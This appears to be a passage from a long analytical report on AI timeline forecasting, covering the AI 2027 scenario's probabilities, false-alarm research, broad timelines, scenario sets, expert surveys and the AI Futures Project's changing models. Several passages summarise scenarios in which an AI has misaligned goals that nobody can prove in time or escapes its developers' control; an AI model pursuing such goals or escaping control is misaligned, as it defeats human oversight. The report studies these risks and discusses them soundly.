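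AI 2027 gives reasons for each step of its story. Suppose the plot needs six things: a company automates coding, that greatly speeds up its research, the resulting AI has the wrong goals, nobody can prove this in time, China is close behind, and the people in charge continue anyway. If each is 80% likely given the ones before, the probability of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who found each step convincing may finish the story feeling about 80% sure of the whole. If the story must also finish by the end of 2027, and the chance of that is 25% even when the plot is right, the total falls below 7%. The research appendices may have added to readers' overconfidence. A physicist who blogs as titotal, and who mainly criticized the timelines model, suspected that the scenario spread because it paired a gripping story with research that looked rigorous.

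The authors defend the story as one example from a large family of similar futures. Suppose that half the time a step fails, something else happens that has the same effect. China might build a comparable model instead of stealing one, or a company might press on because of a domestic rival. The chance that each step happens in some form then rises from 80% to 90%. With six steps, a future much like the story has a 53% chance, though the exact plot is still improbable.

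Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a scenario look less likely than it is. An engineer in 1961 could have split a Moon landing into twelve steps, given each an 80% chance and concluded that NASA had a 7% chance of success. That calculation leaves out the people who look for another route when the first one fails. A company that wants to automate its research can also look for other routes, so the steps it is trying to achieve probably have more alternatives than the steps that depend on people making mistakes they are trying to avoid.

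The strength of this defence depends on how broadly the family of scenarios is defined. If it includes every future in which AI causes serious trouble, it is likely but gives a government almost no guidance on what to prepare for. A narrower family, with the theft, the leak and the committee vote, is more useful but much less probable. The objection therefore succeeds against readers of AI 2027 who expect those particular events. It has less force against readers who conclude that automating research could leave very little time to deal with a misaligned AI, since many different plots lead to that situation.

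### What missed dates do to later warnings

Yudkowsky's objection to the title depends on the claim that people who have heard a false alarm pay less attention to the next one. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, because they are frequent and researchers can measure what happens after them.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed more than 20,000 American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). About three in four tornado warnings in the United States were false alarms at the time. They compared casualties in areas with higher and lower recent false-alarm rates, allowing for factors such as tornado strength and time of day. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between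 the areas could explain part of the gap.

Hurricanes gave a different result. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after hurricanes Bertha and Fran had each prompted evacuation orders in the same summer. Many people had left for Bertha and later learned they hadn't needed to, but Dow and Cutter found little sign that this affected whether they left for Fran. People deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane have days to follow the forecasts and judge the storm for themselves, while someone under a tornado warning has only minutes to decide whether to trust it.

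The most useful study for AI forecasters may be *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), in which Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants in a laboratory game decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt was a false alarm. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both the decisions and the participants' willingness to follow the advice.

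These results apply only partly to AI. Residents of Oklahoma hear enough tornado warnings to learn how often to trust them, but nobody has seen enough predicted dates for an intelligence explosion pass to do the same. People also know within hours or days whether a weather warning was right, while AI milestones are vague enough to argue about afterwards, which could reduce the damage from a missed date or spread it more widely. The public may not distinguish between forecasters, in which case Musk's missed dates also hurt Kokotajlo's credibility. Officials also have a stronger reason to remember who warned them, because a government that slows its AI industry unnecessarily loses far more than a family that shelters for an hour during a false tornado alarm.

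If Marcus described Krishnan's reaction correctly, the damage can also start earlier than the weather studies suggest. In November 2025, the year 2027 was still more than a year away, and no prediction about superintelligence had failed. A senior official was angry because a forecaster had publicly changed his mind, as forecasters should when the evidence changes. Tornado research is of little help here, because a tornado warning ends before anyone has time to revise it.

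Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a forecaster correctly gives an event a 20% chance of happening in a particular year, nothing will happen four times out of five. Officials who punish forecasters each time nothing happens will get fewer warnings, including fewer about events that do happen.

### What the return to 2027 changes

The forecast moved earlier on 10 November 2026, a year after it had stood at "around 2030". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and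 his co-authors calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The reversal refutes the accusation that the dates only ever move later. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved them earlier, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The reversal also makes the forecast easier to discredit. If "likely" means 60% and the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2027, an onlooker who trusted the forecaster and the sceptic equally should then give the sceptic about a 71% chance of being right, compared with 57% under the looser forecast.

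However, the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters are also urgently calling for a pause. If companies or governments slow down somewhat and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecasters and their critics will both claim to have been right. The forecasters could prevent much of that argument by saying now how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

A new forecast of 2027 is also not evidence that the old one was right, and it reflects badly on the forecasts in between. In August 2026 the team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling had left them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later they saw an apparent acceleration that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. If the acceleration is real, that model's Brier score on it is above 0.92, close to the worst possible. If it isn't, the team has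 based their new timelines on a mistake.

Large swings in a forecast are themselves a warning sign. When a good forecaster starts with probability *p* for an event, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. Suppose someone gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 25% chance in April 2025, cut that to 10%, and then raised it to 50%. With more than a year to go, the squared changes already add up to 0.18, nearly the full 0.19 expected on average for a forecast that starts at 25%. A forecaster can exceed the average on one question by bad luck, but doing so on question after question would mean that the forecaster was overreacting to news.

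Several critics think the AI Futures team has overreacted this time. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate that moved the date. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal OpenAI data to argue that the length of real tasks its AI can complete grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implied. He and the team therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving now as well as about the future.

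The new evidence barely answers the objection about detail. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research. Its findings don't show whether an AI that excels at research would go on to surpass experts at everything else, where many sceptics expect progress to stall. In the six-step example, making one step certain raises the probability of the whole plot only from 26% to 33%. A reader who thinks METR's report confirms the theft, the deception and the committee vote has made the same mistake as the analysts in 1982.

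The risk of a false alarm has grown because the same people have now warned about the same year twice. Their November post was headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", with the probabilities in the text below, so many people will again remember the year without its probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if the year passes uneventfully.

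## The view that forecasters should publish a range instead of a year

In *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tells readers to have "neither short timelines nor long timelines — but broad timelines", meaning an AGI forecast that spreads its probability over decades. He thinks it is a mistake to argue over whether AGI is near or far. On this view, no single year or story should represent the whole forecast.

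Ord argues this partly because well-informed people disagree widely and draw on evidence from different fields. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that almost everyone with a forecast outside it is wrong, even though their peers will have better judgment than they do about half the time. Ord also points out that people known for a particular date often have broad forecasts themselves.

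Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands this and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, because it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. Ord admits that "no idea" makes the forecast sound less informative than it is, but he prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

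He also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The current term gets 28%, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. A government that planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning for the wrong one.

The argument from disagreement holds only if the people who disagree are equally well placed to judge. One commenter on the essay gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account made that forecast only a bit wider and later. New evidence can also leave some forecasters better informed than others. Someone who trusts METR's estimate from inside Anthropic has reason to give less weight to forecasts made before it.

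Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He is forecasting "transformative AI", which he defines roughly as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that people could argue for years over whether AI had met that definition. Ord replied that a precise definition, such as AI that can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, has problems too, because the forecast then depends on the last 1%. Those might be jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons, which have little to do with how long anyone has to solve alignment.

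### What broad timelines mean for planning

Ord thinks governments, civil society and academics should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have moved from insuring against an early date to betting on one. He used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

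These conclusions depend on his numbers. Anyone who accepts the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues should discount the book by much more than a fifth.

Ord's other point about planning counts against the view that only the order of events matters. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects a world much like today's and events similar to those in AI 2027. By 2035, different companies could be leading, a financial bubble may have burst, and unemployment could be in double digits. China would have had 13 years since the American export controls to build its own chip industry, and might be ahead. AI 2027 depends on China being behind, so a long enough delay could change who is racing whom as well as the date.

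### The dispute over the modal year

Under the essay, a reader told Lifland that it felt a bit disingenuous to set the story in the year the authors thought most likely when their median estimates were later. The reader would have chosen a date between 2028 and 2030, because he shared Yudkowsky's worry that the authors would lose credibility if nothing dramatic happened in 2027. Lifland defended using the most likely year but agreed that the authors should consider how the public will react.

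Another commenter replied that readers can more easily criticise a story step by step if it leaves out unexpected delays. The commenter added that it could be just as prudent to warn people about a large risk that may come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

In his essay, Ord calls AI 2027 an important illustrative scenario and complains that many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. He doesn't take a side on which year the scenario should have used. His objection applies to any single year, because most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". Using the median year would not have solved this, because the event is never more likely to happen in the median year than in the modal year.

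It is harder to say what forecasters should tell the public instead. One commenter suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, because American colleges report students' test scores in a similar way. The reader who had questioned Lifland thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people. Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That statement is short and gives two dates, but whether it is true depends on who counts as a leading forecaster.

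### Several stories at different speeds

Forecasters can write several scenarios that unfold at different speeds to describe the world in which a milestone arrives, which a range of dates leaves out. In November 2025, Kokotajlo shared a slower scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), by romeo, who wrote it over three Sundays and calls it his mainline scenario. In it, a superhuman coder appears in 2032, five years later than in AI 2027. By then AI is the top social issue in the United States, unemployment is 7% or 8%, and China can mass-produce chips with its own advanced chipmaking machines.

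The story then splits by takeoff speed. In the fast branch, AIs help invent algorithms that learn from little data, as brains do, and superintelligence follows within months. The United States is ahead and eventually loses control of its AI. In the slow branch, AIs have to keep learning from experience, so the supply of data limits their progress, and superintelligence is initially about 18 months away. China overtakes the United States by producing more robots and chips, and it keeps control of its AI.

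Unlike AI 2027, which branches on a committee's decision, this story branches on a technical fact that nobody chooses. romeo warns that he doesn't think China is any better at preventing an AI takeover, and that the two outcomes differ because of other things that tend to accompany a fast or slow takeoff. His summary doesn't give a probability for either branch, but it does give a percentile for one assumption. After talking to experts, he thinks China's progress in chipmaking machines is faster in the story than he should expect, closer to his 30th percentile than his median.

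Official scenarios tend to fix the date and vary the capability. For example, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four broad possibilities.

| Scenario | What leading AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
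| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, with people setting goals and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals that the AI can revise |

Each scenario has two variants, such as an AI that works only in digital settings or one that becomes superintelligent. Hobbs and colleagues score the scenarios on nine abilities, from language to robotics, so they differ in what AI is good at as well as how fast it improves. They assign no probabilities because they think the evidence is too uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which includes these scenarios, also calls all four plausible.

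The scenarios can all be plausible without being equally likely. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers fell within the two middle scenarios, although every expert thought a wide range was plausible. The same trajectories could also unfold on other timescales. For example, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop, or improve slowly until 2030 and reach human level decades later.

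Ranges go out of date too. The OECD paper used information up to October 2025, and AI improved substantially in the following months. In June 2026 the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in which AI progress slows but does not stall even in the slowest scenarios.

The British set has five stories on three capability paths. It varies six things: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Two of the stories assume the same continued progress, but one has an economic boom in which people stay involved in most tasks, while the other has widespread job losses and profits that mostly go abroad. The Government Office for Science said that likelihoods were outside its scope. It also wrote only one story for the fastest path, in which companies neglect safety and misaligned AI poses severe risks, so readers can't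 compare a fast future that goes badly with one that goes well. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, addresses this by giving every scenario two endings.

Scenario planners were working without probabilities long before AI. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's group at Shell wrote stories about the future of oil, including some in which producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. Wack later explained in the *Harvard Business Review* (1985) that he wanted the stories to change how managers pictured their world, so that they would recognise a shock early, and that they weren't forecasts. He also separated what was already on its way from what was still open. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can say that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. Shell's managers had thought about an oil shock before the 1973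 embargo, and the company's admirers credit this for its quick response, although one success is weak evidence for a method.

### How far apart the experts are

Current forecasts run from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because people are forecasting different things. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his latest range in an October 2026 interview reported in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In late November, Inc. Russia reported a new probability from his co-founder Shane Legg. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews.

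*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most careful survey. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its demanding definition of AGI requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

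| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | AGI, with no definition reported | None reported | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | None reported | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
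| 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | None reported | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years, 19% in three to five years, 4% never |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | None stated | Median 2038 |
| Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Median 2047 |
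| AI experts, April to May 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

The condition on the last two rows makes a difference. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only if that happens. Without the condition, the forecast reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is around 2057, if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. The chance by 2039 falls from 25% to 20%. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

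The panel's dates may be too late. Experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey also predates METR's November report. The panel's next two rounds focused on risks and benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

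Some forecasts are too vague to compare. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ended its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make it correct.

A forecast can shift even when it is given as a range. In December 2025, Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). That range, roughly 2030 to 2035, doesn't overlap with the one he gave ten months later. He gave no probability for either range, so it is hard to tell whether he was badly surprised or had only described the middle of a wider forecast. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

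### Where ranges mislead

A minister who hears that AGI could arrive next year or after 2050 may conclude that nobody knows and do nothing. Ord expects many ministers to believe whichever date in the range they prefer. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, and by then only crude measures will be left. Ord is right about how ministers should act, but that doesn't show that a range will persuade them to do so, and a single year at least gives them a deadline.

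Very wide intervals make the problem worse. One reader of the essay noted that in Kokotajlo's forecast, the AI Futures Project's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. A minister can do little with a span of 168 years. The same forecast also gives the probability that superintelligence arrives before a particular deadline, such as the next election, which is more useful.

Forecasters can also say which part of the range to prepare for first. The commenter who gave even odds of full research automation within five years thought most people should still focus on early arrival. Early arrival is riskier, and it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

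Sets of scenarios allow a different evasion, because readers can choose the future that demands least of them. Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that people given three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. The British government says departments should test a policy against every scenario instead of choosing one. But money is limited, and a department that spends nothing on the take-off scenario is acting as if its probability were close to zero, even if nobody has written down an estimate.

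Attaching probabilities to scenarios is harder than it looks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. A critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected much less had no scenario that matched their forecast. The panellists also estimated what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match, and the institute reported those shares as probabilities, though it later corrected the wording.

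A range can also hide the assumptions behind it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the institute's panel, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. A pooled range can look the same whether everyone is unsure or two confident groups disagree.

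Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI's 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Their disagreement may therefore not be about the speed of measurable progress. Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it.

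Suppose one forecaster thinks benchmark gains carry over to real work and gives a milestone a 70% chance of being reached by 2030, while another thinks they don't and gives it 10%. The average is 40%, which neither believes. If a good trial then shows that the gains carry over, the estimate should rise towards 70%, but someone who saw only the average would not know that the trial mattered. Forecasters can make this clear by publishing a separate range for each answer to the disputed question, along with the probability they give to each answer.

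## Why the forecast dates moved between 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Lifland's median date for AGI was 2031. By November it was 2035, and a year later he and his co-authors put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo's dates moved in the same directions, though not as far. Forecasters can change their dates because they learn from evidence or because their method is unstable, and you can't tell which from the dates alone. It helps to ask whether each change was prompted by an event in AI, a mistake the forecasters found in their own work, or a new guess about a number that nobody can measure.

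| Forecast made in | Coding, Kokotajlo | Coding, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | Superhuman coder: 2030 | 2028 | 2031 | Modelling for *AI 2027* |
| July and August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: largely agreed with another forecaster's longer timelines. Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
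| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were running behind the story. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AC: late 2029 | AC: early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model was finished, with little further change |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028 | AC: mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Time horizons were growing faster, and coding agents had improved |
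| August 2026 | AC: November 2027 | AC: January 2030 | – | – | New ways to estimate when coding will be automated |
| November 2026 | SAR: likely in 2027 | SAR: likely in 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The dates up to January 2026 are medians from the AI Futures Project's own record. For April, the project reported only that the AGI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, so the April dates in the table are the January medians minus that amount.

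The last two rows are hard to compare because they concern different milestones, but Kokotajlo's forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher can be compared. In August he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he thought it likely in 2027. The August forecasts were also the first that all assumed the fastest feasible progress. Until then the team had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, so a small part of the shift to earlier dates in August could come from the change in wording.

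### What lengthened the forecasts in 2025

Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back by a year in February 2025, before publication, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had persuaded him that an AI with top benchmark scores would still have several gaps to close before it could automate coding. He suspected he was receptive to the argument because of the "pretraining slowdown", the disappointing results companies were then getting from simply training bigger models.

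He moved his forecast in August after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt had already pushed his own forecast later in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it hadn't. Most of the ways he could still imagine AI research becoming fully automated before 2028 required an advance large enough to break the trend. He accepted that a steady trend was some reason to expect automation by 2033, but thought the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed this.

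Kokotajlo was therefore responding partly to something that had not happened. Lifland pushed his median back by four years in seven months, and most of the reasons he gave concerned his own modelling. He attributed the July move to 2033 to corrections to the timelines model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. In November he moved the median to 2035 after early results from the model's replacement.

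### Doublings that get shorter

The main dispute about the April 2025 model was over the shape of a curve. If the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, it grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here H₀ is today's horizon, T is the doubling time and t is the time elapsed. Growth is *superexponential* if each doubling takes less time than the one before. In many runs of the April model, each doubling took 10% less time than its predecessor. The horizon then follows a different formula:

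H(t) = H₀ / (1 − 0.1t/T)^6.58

The exponent is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. The bracket reaches zero at t = 10T, where the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling time, T, is 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months.

There is a reasonable argument for an infinite horizon. Someone who can complete a two-year project probably needs few new skills to complete a four-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks takes a lot of learning. An AI with all the relevant skills could work on tasks of any length, so its measured horizon would have no limit. For AI to get there, the curve has to bend upwards at some point, but the argument doesn't show that the bend has already started or that 10% is the right figure.

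In June 2025 titotal found that the model's early dates came from its assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, takes less time than the last. In runs with this superexponential growth, the starting horizon made very little difference. With Lifland and Jurkovic's numbers, going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but only 37 months if each doubling after the first is 10% shorter than the one before. If the best AI of early 2025 could manage only one-second tasks, constant doubling would take 44 months longer. The superexponential version would take only five months longer, because its horizon reaches infinity by month 45 wherever it starts.

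If a forecast hardly changes when its main measurement is wrong by a factor of 900, its date comes from the assumed curve. The forecasters had presented the model as an extrapolation of measured progress, so this was a serious flaw. They corrected it, and Lifland's median moved back two years that July, partly for this reason. They still think superexponential growth is plausible. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the question of how much the trend will bend as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, since people strongly disagree about the answer and different answers can lead to vastly different dates.

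Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted different curves to part of the data from 2023 onwards and checked how well each predicted the rest. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On those three, the best fit was a straight line followed by a steeper one, which beat a hyperbola, a curve that runs to infinity. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. Epoch AI thinks progress sped up because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This evidence suggests that a new technique moved AI onto a faster exponential, rather than that growth keeps accelerating by itself. But two lines and a gentle curve are hard to tell apart over three years, and a forecast to 2030 depends heavily on which is right.

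### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model that simulates how AI progress would speed up, whereas its previous model had mostly assumed the speedup. The new model's central quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles.

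The model simulates a feedback loop. More effective compute produces a more capable AI, which takes over a larger share of coding. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and so raise effective compute again. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips the company can spare. How much it learns from each experiment depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and AI gradually takes over that work too. As before, the forecasters run the model many times, then adjust the results by judgement.

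The forecasters still have to decide how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. In December they chose a time horizon as the threshold and extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would reach it.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research much less before it could fully automate coding. There was no reliable measurement of that speedup in 2025, so the team replaced one judgement with another that it thought was better founded. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that the new model's assumed speedup was too low.

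Lifland had allowed for mistakes of this kind in April 2025, when he forecast a later date for the superhuman coder than his models gave. In August 2026 he still thought that later date looked closer to right. He again forecast a later date than the new model gave, but by a smaller margin, because the team had tested this model far more thoroughly.

### What a faster doubling time is worth

By April 2026, forecasters had new evidence from METR, which had released a new version of its time-horizon test and measured several new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

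A simplified calculation with a constant doubling time shows how much each change matters. Suppose the best AI in April 2026 had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The requirement is stated in years, with no conversion to hours, but a year here should mean a working year of about 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 1.5 hours | At 5.5 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
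| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 12.0 | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 10.4 | 57 months | 42 months |

The old doubling time and requirement put the arrival of the Automated Coder in October 2031, and the new ones put it two years earlier, in October 2029. The faster doubling time alone would bring the date 18 months closer, and the lower requirement alone would bring it nine months closer. Together they bring it 24 months closer rather than 27, because each doubling that the lower requirement removes is now shorter. Reading "one year" as a calendar year of 8,766 hours would add two more doublings, or about eight to twelve months.

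Most of the gain in this example comes from the doubling time, which forecasters can correct using METR's data. The requirement is a guess, and Kokotajlo changed his estimate of it by a factor of three after seeing a single impressive model. Even the doubling time depended partly on how it was measured, since METR's new test showed a faster trend than its old one.

Kokotajlo's actual medians were late 2029 before the change and mid-2028 after it, both earlier than the simple sum gives. His model allows doubling times to shorten and AI to speed up the research. It also allows for changes in the growth of computing power and research staff, which can make the dates later. Even in the simple sum, with ten or more doublings still to go, an error of one month in the doubling time moves the date by at least ten months. The forecast should therefore shift by a year or two as measurements improve,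 which is a reason not to rely much on the exact date.

### Three methods that agreed

The August update changed the method more than the dates. The team no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, partly because it was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So it added two other ways of setting the threshold. The first uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the forecasters guessed how much such a company would be earning when it automated coding.

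The method they preferred uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His full model gave an earlier date because it has growth speeding up as AI takes over more of the coding.

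Each of those three inputs is uncertain. Programmers in a METR trial worked only 4% to 20% faster with AI, although METR thought this result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If current uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation would give May 2029, and an uplift of 1.04 would give spring 2030.

By contrast, employee surveys at Anthropic suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. But the 1.25 was a median from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey about a different model. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months after allowing for the second model being ahead of trend and deferring somewhat to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

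Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made them more confident. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking because he had guessed the inputs without doing the arithmetic first. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen what the simplified uplift model gave before he chose his own values. All three dates then went through the same simulation of how AI speeds up research, so a mistake there would affect all three.

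*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that its authors still disagreed widely, even though they had built the model together and were looking at the same evidence. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on algorithms and training compute, staff surveys, and records of spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 employees.

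The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

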